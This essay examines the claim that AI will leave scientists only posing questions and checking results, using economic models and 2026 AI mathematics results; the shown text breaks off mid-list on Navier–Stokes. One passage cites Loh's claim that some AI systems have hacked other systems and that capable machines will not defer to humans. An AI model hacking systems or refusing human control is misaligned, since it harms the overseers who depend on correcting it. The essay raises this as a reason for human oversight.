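# Scientists as Question-Posers and Checkers: AI-Accelerated Research and the Craft of Science

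## The steps of research and the claim about them

The researcher who asked a question has usually also looked for the answer, checked it and explained it to colleagues, often with help from students and collaborators. AI systems can now do much of the work between asking a question and checking the answer. They find proofs, write and run code, analyse data and draft papers. Some mathematicians and scientists have concluded that people will keep only two roles, deciding what to ask and checking the results. This two-role claim has been discussed most fully in mathematics, where AI settled a series of famous open problems in 2026, but people also make it about laboratory science and software.

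Researchers, and later an AI system, tried to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a problem about polynomials. A solution would show how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones when the input has no special pattern. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that some specialists and graduate students built their whole research programmes around it. They proved many special cases, and one attempt at a full proof turned out to be wrong. Then a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran an AI system on the problem. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day of the run.

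### Posing, doing, checking and digestion

The separate steps are easier to see in a much smaller problem. Adding the odd numbers in order gives 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Every total so far is a square number.

*Posing* means choosing a problem, framing it and saying what would count as an answer. In this example, somebody has to decide that the pattern deserves attention and turn it into the precise statement that, for every whole number n, the first n odd numbers add up to n². A statement that people have reason to believe but have not proved is called a conjecture. Whoever poses it also has to say what would settle it, which here is either an argument that covers every n or a single n for which the total is not n². Even if a computer confirmed the first million totals, the conjecture would still be open, because the next total might fail.

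*Doing* is the work between question and result. In mathematics that mostly means finding a proof, a chain of steps in which each follows logically from earlier ones and the last is the statement being proved. One example is the proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Suppose this is true for some number n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 equals (n + 1)², so the statement is also true for n + 1. Since it is true for 1, it is true for 2, then for 3, and so on for every whole number after that. In other fields, doing means running the experiment, writing the code or analysing the data.

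*Checking* starts with correctness, such as whether the algebra is right and whether the argument begins at 1. It also covers whether the result is new, whether its author has credited the right people, and whether it answers the question somebody asked. The result about odd numbers is correct but not new, because mathematicians have known it since antiquity.

*Digestion* is what a field does with a correct result. People explain it, connect it to what they already know and start using it. The proof above is sound, but it gives little sense of why squares should turn up. A picture helps to show why. If n² dots are arranged in a square, making the next larger square takes one more dot for each of the n rows, one for each of the n columns, and one for the corner. That is 2n + 1 dots, which is the next odd number. The picture also leads back to posing, because it suggests the new question of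 how many dots must be added to a cube to get the next larger cube. (The answers begin 7, 19, 37.) The term "digestion" comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides the path from proof to textbook into more stages than this section does.

Other papers divide research differently. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists six stages, from discovery to communication and application. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, lists three components: choosing the questions, developing new theories and definitions, and finding and proving the answers.

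Their middle component is hard to classify as either posing or doing. A new theory determines which questions people can ask, and developing it is often most of the work of answering them. Abouzaid and colleagues use the Poincaré conjecture as an example. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new way of describing how they change. It is hard to say whether Thurston was posing or doing, so a forecast that machines will take over "the doing" is vague unless it specifies who will do work like his.

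Experimental science has the same steps, though they are less clearly separated. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes a cycle of forming a hypothesis, deducing its consequences, designing and running an experiment, interpreting the result and revising one's beliefs. Experimental science differs from mathematics mainly in how results are checked. In *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, Trefethen (2026) calls mathematics the only discipline in which a problem can be posed and then settled unambiguously a century later. A biologist who wants to check a colleague's experiment may have to run it again, repeating much of the original work.

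### Formal proofs, language models and agents

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose with equations, and readers check them by following the argument. A formal proof is one in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. Lean is the language that comes up most often in the debate about AI. In Lean, the odd-number result looks like this:

```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
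  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. `Finset.range n` stands for the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and `2 * i + 1` turns each into an odd number. The rest is the proof, which uses the same step from one number to the next as before. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the author.

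They do have to read the statement. Suppose the author had written the odd numbers as `2 * i - 1`, forgetting that i starts at 0 and that Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0 when it works with whole numbers from 0 upward. Lean would then accept a valid proof that the total is (n − 1)², and the author would believe something false about odd numbers.

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is roughly a word. It can write an answer, a computer program or a proof by repeatedly adding the predicted token to the text and predicting the next one, but this procedure doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct.

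Liu gives the common definition of an AI agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model. When the model writes a request for a literature search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A harness can also run code, store notes, send a draft proof to Lean and return the error messages, or divide a job among many agents. This lets a program that continues text work on one problem for days. Liu says exploring a research problem takes an agent days and a person months or years.

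### Three forms of the claim

In its weak form, the two-role claim says that people will spend more of their time posing and checking than they used to. Tao holds something close to this. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), he thinks that once AI makes routine problem-solving easy, the scarce skills will be picking a problem worth solving, planning how to tackle it and making sure that the answer holds up. The weak form leaves room for mathematicians who still prove theorems, and even a modest shift in working hours would make it true.

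The strong form of the claim is that people will do nothing but pose questions and check results. This is much bolder, and it could be wrong in more than one way. People might keep some of the doing, perhaps the parts that call for new theories. They might also keep digestion, which the claim leaves out. If researchers only pose and check, then machines digest the results, nobody does, or "checking" has come to include understanding.

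In 1994, Thurston rejected a proposal to split the mathematical profession in a similar way, into "speculation" and "proving". He thought the split kept alive the myth that mathematicians measure progress by counting theorems, when "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

In the final form, machines also pose the questions and check the answers. An article in Physics World asks why AI should not generate the questions too if it can produce solutions and check them. King's "AI Scientists" are built to originate hypotheses, test them and revise their beliefs. King still considers people better than machines at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. In an interview with AIhub, King expected autonomous AI to set research questions and direct research eventually, but did not think this was close.

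The final form of the claim conflicts with the strong form because people would lose the two jobs that they keep permanently under the strong form. Evidence that machines are improving at every part of research therefore supports the strong form only up to a point, and beyond that counts against it. The weak form could be true for years before either of the others is.

Any of the three might also hold in one field and fail in another. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests that agents may soon propose hypotheses and design experiments across science, and that the biggest question for policymakers and funders would then be how to validate all the resulting ideas. People would then do much of the checking and a shrinking share of the question-posing. An article in The Transmitter expects something different for part of neuroscience. It predicts that a researcher who wants to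 know whether neurons in some brain area respond to visual stimuli will soon find it easier to have an agent work out the answer from public data. In that case, people would still pose the questions but do little of the work of answering them.

### "Idea generators", and what "reduced" adds

People often say that AI will reduce scientists to idea generators and verifiers. Two words in that sentence are problematic.

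An idea can be the choice of a problem or the thought that solves it. In the odd-number example, "are these totals always squares?" is the first kind and "wrap each odd number around the edge of the last square" is the second. A person could have either without the other. People who say that humans will remain the idea generators usually mean the first kind. But the headline of The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* uses "idea generation" for what machines can now produce with very little effort, and verification is the new bottleneck. A reader who confuses the two uses could conclude that people will specialise in the work that machines now do easily.

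The two senses are fairly easy to tell apart in the case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson and Ambainis had the idea of asking, and the AI system found the proof, although PSI credits earlier work by several mathematicians for ideas on which the proof builds. In other cases the two senses are harder to separate. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues asked a Google model to prove a simple case of a result they wanted. The clarity of its proof showed them how to handle the general case. Vakil asked, "Who is that idea due to?" and did not know the answer.

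Even choosing a problem takes more than one skill. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) points out that people arrive at conjectures by different routes. Sometimes they notice a pattern, as with the odd numbers. Sometimes they choose a statement because it would imply something else they want, and only then ask whether it is true. Aaronson and Ambainis took the second route with their statement about polynomials, which they had shown would settle the question about quantum computers if true. A machine might be good at spotting patterns but poor at judging which results would be useful.

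The word "reduce" implies a loss, but the same working day could be described as good news by saying that AI will free scientists to concentrate on questions and verification. Which wording is fair depends on what one thinks the valuable part of research was. Abouzaid and colleagues hold that most of the important parts of modern research lie in working out what the question is and building the framework for answering it. On that view, a life of posing questions is hardly a demotion. Geordie Williamson, another mathematician in the Quanta Magazine article, says that the value of a craft to which people have dedicated their lives may be greatly diminished. Aaronson says he was satisfied that the conjecture was true but disappointed that people did not get there before the machines. How researchers will spend their time is a factual matter, separate from whether they will be worse off. Someone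 could accept any of the three forms of the claim and answer the second question either way.

### The questions the claim raises

- Why should cheap answers push people towards asking and checking, and what stops machines from making those cheap as well?
- What did the people involved in the AI results of 2026 actually do?
- Can someone go on posing good questions without working on the answers? A speaker at a Stanford meeting, in Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center*, said that AI changes which problems are tractable and "doesn't tell us what problems matter". Is that a lasting limit?
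- Once Lean has accepted a proof, what is left for a person to check?
- Who finds the mistakes in experiments, data analysis and software, where there is often nothing like Lean to appeal to?
- Who turns a correct result into something that other researchers understand and can use?
- Can people judge work that they no longer do? Sontag, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, compares the future mathematician to a conductor, and asks how much a conductor must know about playing each instrument.
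- How will beginners become experts if machines solve the problems on which beginners used to learn?
- Who deserves credit for a machine's proof, and what should a hiring committee count?
- If knowledge grows faster and researchers enjoy their work less, is that a loss, and to whom?
- Which form of the claim does the evidence support, and in which fields?

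## The economic argument that people will move to asking and checking

The main argument for the two-role claim is economic. It concerns where human time becomes scarce once machines do most of the work between question and answer, and it has four steps:

1. AI makes doing cheap.
2. Posing and checking stay expensive, because they take up human time.
3. A finished result needs all three, so the slow steps set the pace.
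4. Researchers therefore spend their time on posing and checking.

Someone could reject any one of these and accept the rest. An invented project shows how they fit together.

### A project of 100 hours

Suppose a project takes a team 10 hours of posing, 70 of doing and 20 of checking. If a machine takes over the doing and works 100 times faster, the 70 hours shrink to 0.7 and the whole project takes 30.7 hours, which is only 3.3 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave 30 hours of human work, two thirds of it checking. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

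Case (a) assumes that the machine is always right. In case (b), half of its results fail the check, so the team needs two on average to get a good one. The second result takes almost no time to produce, but the team has to check it too, which raises the total to 51.4 hours. In case (c), an automatic checker spends 1 hour on each result. The project then takes 13.4 hours, and nearly all the human time goes to posing questions.

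| | Posing | Doing | Checking | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| (a) Doing 100 times faster | 10 | 0.7 | 20 | 30.7 |
| (b) Half the results also fail | 10 | 1.4 | 40 | 51.4 |
| (c) Automatic checking as well | 10 | 1.4 | 2 | 13.4 |

Whether people end up mostly posing questions or mostly checking results therefore depends on which task is automated next. If AI became good at choosing questions before it became good at checking results, people would do little besides checking.

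Reliability matters more than speed here. With checking by hand, the project takes 10 + 20.7/p hours, where p is the share of the machine's results that pass. At p = 0.23 this is 100 hours, and a team whose machine succeeds less often than that would save time by not using it. This fits Tao's rule of thumb, reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, that the amount of AI a mathematician can use before the output turns to slop is roughly proportional to how strict the checking is. Mathematics with strict automatic checking looks more like case (c). Brune and van Erven (2026) write in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, that "the main bottleneck is no longer finding proofs, but our imagination".

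The table has no column for digestion, which would add hours to every row if people went on doing it.

### Is doing becoming cheap?

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the standard model of this kind in 2018. In it, machines take over some tasks and displace the people who did them, while new tasks appear that people still do better, a process economists call reinstatement. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) summarises it, whether wages rise or fall depends on which process is faster.

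In research, displacement would mean an AI system finding proofs that a mathematician used to find, and checking those proofs would be one of the new tasks. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) suggests others, such as interpreting what machines have found and repairing and formalising the existing literature. The claim that scientists will mainly pose questions and check answers is a forecast about which new tasks will replace the ones they lose, and it does not follow from the model.

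The premise that doing the work becomes cheap is well supported in mathematics, where Etingof and Gerovitch say language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. The premise is much weaker where the work involves handling materials or patients. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physically testing it barely changes. For example, AI can predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone still has to make the crystals.

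Drug development has even become more expensive despite better computing. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a trend called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Clinical trials need volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could make them harder to find, because as it gets better at tailoring treatments to small groups, fewer patients qualify for each trial. Old medical records can't replace the trials because they show correlations but can't establish what caused what.

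Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model this kind of research as a search with two stages, predicting and testing. For example, a chemist who can include or leave out each of N molecular building blocks has 2ᴺ candidate drugs, which is 8 when N is 3 and more than a billion when N is 30. A predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success. The chemist tests the candidates from most to least likely to succeed, and stops at the first success or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test. If a successful drug is worth 1 and a test costs 0.02, testing stops once the chance falls below 2%.

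Better predictions rank good candidates higher, so the chemist succeeds more often and after fewer tests. But Agrawal and colleagues warn that these gains may not appear unless someone also pays for more testing capacity, because slow tests hold research back more when hypotheses come faster.

In a related model, *Superhuman science* finds that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. Suppose AI improves the chance of success per candidate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A company that was already testing now needs about 10 tests per success instead of 100. But a company whose tests each cost 5% of what a success is worth would not have tested before and now will.

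These models fit the two-role claim imperfectly because a test in them is an experiment, and running an experiment is doing, even when its purpose is to check a hypothesis. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a positive test is always right, so their model has no separate step for checking the experiment. For a drug laboratory, the economic argument implies that people will move to running experiments or building the robots that run them. Agrawal and colleagues also discuss "self-driving labs", where an AI system proposes a hypothesis, a robot tests it and the system learns from the outcome. The argument supports a move to posing and checking only in fields where most of the doing is thinking or computing.

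### What keeps posing and checking expensive?

Catalini and colleagues make the most direct case that checking will stay scarce. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. They note that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the output in seconds. As machines take on longer jobs, users can no longer judge the output that quickly, and the danger is work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

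They recommend what they call a "sandwich", in which people decide what they want, machines carry it out, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. This is close to the strong form of the two-role claim, except that they also give people work in areas so new that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Yet Catalini and colleagues think that the sandwich tends to break down. Each time experts correct a machine's work, they create data that can train their replacement, and fewer beginners get the routine practice that would make them experts. In their view, the economic pressure that creates the checking job also erodes it, unless companies and governments spend money to maintain it.

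Catalini and colleagues object to letting machines check machines, as in case (c), because an AI auditor probably shares the blind spots of the AI it audits, so their agreement proves little. This is a good objection to one language model grading another, but it has much less force against Lean, whose verdict doesn't depend on how plausible an argument sounds. So the case that human checking is scarce is weakest for formal proofs and stronger where the only available checker is another language model.

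The claim that posing questions will continue to require human effort has less support. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. They treat human judgment as indispensable for some of this work, particularly where data are sparse, but they describe this as an assumption covering roughly the next ten years and don't rule out that AI will acquire such judgment later. Because their model assumes that people will keep doing the judging, it isn't evidence that they will.

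Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, expects scientists to become selectors and evaluators because choosing what to study is a matter of human values, and because nobody can hold a machine accountable for the choice. These reasons are unrelated to cost, and if Tan is right, people will keep both roles even after machines get better at them. But accountability need not take much time, since a laboratory head can sign for a result without spending 20 hours on it. Tan's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect people to keep the roles than to expect them to spend many hours on them.

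### How tightly do the slow steps limit the rest?

In the 100-hour project, every result takes 10 hours of posing and 20 of checking, however long the doing takes. Real research may be more flexible. Jones (2025) quantifies this flexibility in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.

Jones treats the output of a research project as an average of the output at its many tasks, with a parameter θ that sets the kind of average. When θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, and strong performance at one task makes up for poor performance at another. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean (θ = −1) never exceeds 2.

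Now let machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already perform. If s is the share of the research budget that goes on those tasks, the greatest possible speed-up is

(1 − s)^((1 − θ)/θ)

At θ = −1, the cap is 1/(1 − s)². Jones takes s to be about one third, based on US and OECD figures, and gets a cap of 2.25. This is too high, because much of the non-labour spending goes to microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI covers only half of the non-labour tasks, the cap drops to 1.44.

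Giving AI more of researchers' tasks makes a bigger difference. In the same model, infinitely capable AI would speed up research by at most a factor of 4 if it took over a quarter of what researchers now do, and by up to a factor of 225 if it took over 90%. Speeding up research by a factor of 10 requires AI to take over roughly half of their tasks, however capable it is.

The argument depends on θ. Jones relies on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it negative in all of them and near −1 in the median field. Those estimates come from differences between people on a team, so they may not apply exactly to machines. Jones also gives an example from economics, where a computer now does in a minute a regression calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but the field hasn't advanced at anything like that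 rate.

A θ of −1 still allows more substitution than the 100-hour project does. With the project's figures, where 70% of the work becomes 100 times faster, research in Jones's model speeds up 7.3 times instead of 3.3. Researchers can make up for some of the posing or checking by doing much more of the faster work. If attempts take almost no time, for instance, a team might try 20 rough questions instead of spending a week choosing one.

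Agrawal and colleagues go further in their 2026 chapter, where they multiply the productivities of the four stages together. This puts no ceiling on the overall gain, since a hundredfold gain in one stage produces a hundredfold gain overall if the others stay the same. Economists modelling the whole economy tend to assume much tighter limits. Agrawal and colleagues cite a simulation by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which continued automation raises output only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40. The premise that slow steps set the pace is sound up to a point, but models differ on how much it matters.

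Benjamin Jones also expects AI's effect on research to vary by field. In pure mathematics and software, nearly every task is cognitive, so a very capable AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, the need for experiments would limit the gains. This is a problem for the strong form of the claim that people will move to asking and checking. Mathematics is where AI most clearly reduces the work of carrying out research, but it is also where the fewest obstacles prevent AI from taking over the asking and checking. Jones notes in a footnote that progress in AI checking its own work may be critical, because it would reduce the need for human verification.

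### Do people go where the slow steps are?

People will spend time on a slow step only if somebody insists on doing it. A team in case (b) can cut its project from 51.4 hours to 10.7 by skipping the check, but its result then has an even chance of being wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to skip it, because the company keeps the savings and other people bear much of the risk. If that happens, human time doesn't move to checking, and verification debt builds up, a backlog of machine-produced results that people rely on before anyone has properly checked them.

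The argument also doesn't establish how many researchers there will be. A finished result takes 100 hours of human work when done by hand, 30 in case (a), 50 in case (b) and 10 in case (c). Keeping the same number of researchers busy would therefore require demand for about 3.3 times as many results in case (a), twice as many in (b) and ten times as many in (c). If demand grows by less than that, the typical researcher still spends the day posing questions and checking results, but there are fewer researchers.

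The economist Filipe Campante thinks demand for human mathematicians will rise. *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* (Campante, 2026), a guest post on Henry Farrell's newsletter, starts from an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Campante and three co-authors asked some readers to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. A control group saw only real photographs and had to say where they came from. The readers who had struggled with the fakes trusted the news less afterwards, including the *Süddeutsche*, but they visited its site more and were more likely to remain subscribers. Campante concludes that when it gets harder to tell what is true, a source that helps even a little becomes more valuable.

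Campante thinks mathematicians are in the newspaper's position. AI produces work that looks expert, and non-experts can't judge it. Even Tao has had trouble following OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Campante also considers the objection that people may not need to understand something if it works. The reply is that somebody still has to establish that it works, so expertise moves to testing.

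The analogy holds only while a human expert is the best help available. The newspaper's readers had no machine that could reliably spot fakes, but mathematicians have one that can check correctness once a proof is in Lean and somebody has read the statement. Campante's argument best supports the claim that there will be demand for digestion, that is, for people who can explain a proof.

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026), a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, expects overseeing AI to create more jobs than there are people to fill them. Loh argues that people can't expect superior machines to defer to them, because no species has ever left decisions about its own future to a much less capable one. Today's AI systems are also opaque, and some have already hacked other systems. Loh concludes that every point of control, from banking to drinking water, needs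 a human expert in charge. Since there are far more such points than experts, Loh expects that AI companies will have to slow down to the pace of their overseers, or disasters will force them to.

Loh's argument starts from the axiom that people should help humanity flourish, and Loh accepts that without it humans are optional. The argument is weaker where it moves from a job needing to be done to somebody being paid to do it. By Catalini and colleagues' reasoning, a company that leaves a control point unstaffed saves money until something goes wrong, so the jobs Loh describes appear only if laws, insurers or accidents make the company pay.

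Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, also expects demand to grow, although he says in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) that AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas and that every mathematician will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up. Mathematicians have a stake in such forecasts. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Loh quotes, described mathematicians' recent protests about AI as "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field".

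### The materials-science paper that MIT disowned

For about six months, one study seemed to show all this happening in a real laboratory. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a company that in 2022 began giving more than 1,000 materials researchers an AI tool that proposed new materials to test. The company supposedly introduced the tool in waves, so researchers still waiting for it could serve as a control group.

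According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, obtained 39% more patents and created 17% more products. The most productive tenth raised their output by 81%, apparently because they knew which of the machine's suggestions to reject. In this account, the work had moved from thinking up materials to judging the machine's suggestions. More than 80% of the scientists said their job satisfaction had fallen, which Toner-Rodgers attributed to losing the most creative part of the job. One supposedly said, "This is not what I was trained to do."

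Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* reports that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the findings. Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the paper. One of them, Acemoglu, who co-developed the task-based model, called the paper "fantastic".

Then people at MIT began to doubt that the data were real. The university carried out a confidential review in early February 2025 and went public on 16 May. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the truth of the research. It did not disclose the review's outcome, citing student privacy law. It went public because the paper, though unpublished, was already influencing discussions and projections about AI in science. Toner-Rodgers is no longer at MIT, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study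 used data that cannot be trusted*. Quanta Magazine left its article intact and marked every reference to the study with an asterisk.

So none of those percentages, including the fall in job satisfaction, is evidence of anything. Even taken at face value, the paper did not fit the two-role claim, because the machine supplied the ideas, meaning candidate answers, and people judged and tested them. If the data had been sound, they would have shown scientists losing the part of the work that "idea generators" are supposed to keep.

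### Evidence on researchers' time from 2025 and 2026

Without that paper, the evidence is much thinner and mostly indirect. Quanta Magazine describes one small case of the same shift. In 2025 the microbiologists José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, of Imperial College London, tried a Google system that proposes hypotheses. Most of its ideas were poor, but one was the hypothesis they had recently confirmed and not yet published. They then asked their doctoral students and postdocs to review the system's output. This is a move towards judging ideas, but it involves only two research groups, and nobody reported how many hours the review took.

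Catalini and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Harang Ju and Sinan Aral on teams of people and AI. Output per worker rose by 50% and the quality of the text improved, but the results became more alike. If the same happened in research, checkers would have more to read, and what they read would be less varied. Catalini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaced tasks, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where it mostly assisted people. The study concerned young workers in general, not scientists in particular.

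None of these studies recorded how scientists divide their hours among posing questions, doing research and checking results. Such data would be hard to collect. Catalini and colleagues, drawing on the management scholar Ethan Mollick, write that employers' performance measures rarely capture careful checking, and that some employees use AI to do far more while hiding this from their managers.

The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, surveyed its Fellows about AI, and almost 90% thought it likely that little would change in how they do and publish research. An article for the Japanese research institute RIETI cautions that most of these Fellows have tenure, so they have little reason to expect AI to disrupt their work.

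## What people did in the AI mathematics results of 2026

The AI mathematics results of 2026 are more direct evidence than surveys or economic models, because the people involved have described, in varying detail, what they did and what the machines did. People often stepped in between the question and the proof. They moved agents from one approach to another, passed on partial results or told a model to keep going. This steering doesn't fit the claim that people only pose questions and check answers, which would also require the machine to have supplied the key idea every time.

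### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It showed that, for some fixed δ greater than 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, whereas Erdős expected the exponent to approach 1 as n grows.

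OpenAI (2026) tested the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, including the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, reports that the model generated the proof "in one shot". People then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, calls this the first famous open problem that AI solved with "no human intervention" after it was trained and given the problem.

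Mathematicians tended to believe Erdős, so they had mostly tried to prove the conjecture. Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, notes that most of it went into looking for a counterexample. Its main idea was to replace Erdős's grid with points from more and more complicated number systems. Will Sawin explains that a person might have given up on this because the natural way to generalise the grid gives only Erdős's old bound. That approach fixes one number system and uses more and more of its points, and the bound is the same whichever system one picks. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited complexity. He had thought of letting the complexity grow, but found the idea "very scary".

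Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together and asked them to look for one. But she adds that nobody had a reason to do so without the machine's proof. On that view, people lacked a decision about what to look for, which is part of posing a question, and the machine made that decision. Her first point is hard to test, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

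After the machine produced the proof, two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Sawin then found a simpler version of one step. The original proof gave no value for δ, the simplified one in the companion paper gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin later raised it to 0.014. Improving a bound like this is ordinary mathematical work on a question the machine's proof had already settled, so it counts as neither posing nor checking.

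Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the list might begin with "Look for a counterexample". The same measure works for steering if we count the mathematical hints people gave the machine, and for this proof they gave none. Gowers also notes that an expert can manage without a hint by trying every possibility. One missing yes-or-no hint leaves two paths to try, and ten leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A mathematician can't follow that many paths, but a company running thousands of agents sometimes can, so computing power can replace some of the steering.

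### A friend's suggestion and some encouragement

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. According to the conjecture, if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. His map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

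According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the problem and credited his "other close friend fable", Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which had worked during the football World Cup final. Checking took almost no time. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed in the proof language Isabelle that the map is a counterexample, after others had done so in Lean.

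It is much less clear how the model found the map. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) shows why a blind search would probably have failed. A general map of this degree has 120 adjustable numbers in each of its formulas, and together these numbers would have to satisfy 1,329 equations. Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) reports that Alpöge has spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind. His prompts could therefore have contained valuable hints, though they may have contained none. He did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, an anonymous programmer, SonOfLilit, wrote that nobody had published the model's reasoning and tried to reconstruct it. One copy of Fable wrote a set of hints, and a second copy tried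 to follow them. This shows that Fable can find the map with help, but not how much help Alpöge gave.

Anthropic published far more detail about a result from August. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line. These zeros describe how the prime numbers are spread out. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

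By combining results that several mathematicians had published, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. It didn't prove the hypothesis, so it answered a different question from the one Sumner had posed. Sumner's encouragement contained no mathematical hints, but without it the run might have ended after 650 failures. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then checked the proof and wrote a shorter account for experts.

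### Navier–Stokes and the bumblebee

In September people intervened much more. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, and it accepts four possible answers to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. Statements A and B are versions of the claim that a smooth flow always stays smooth. Statements C and D are versions of the claim that a smooth flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

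OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what its staff did:

1. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen, they launched agents on every open one, along with several other problems.
2. They gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others.
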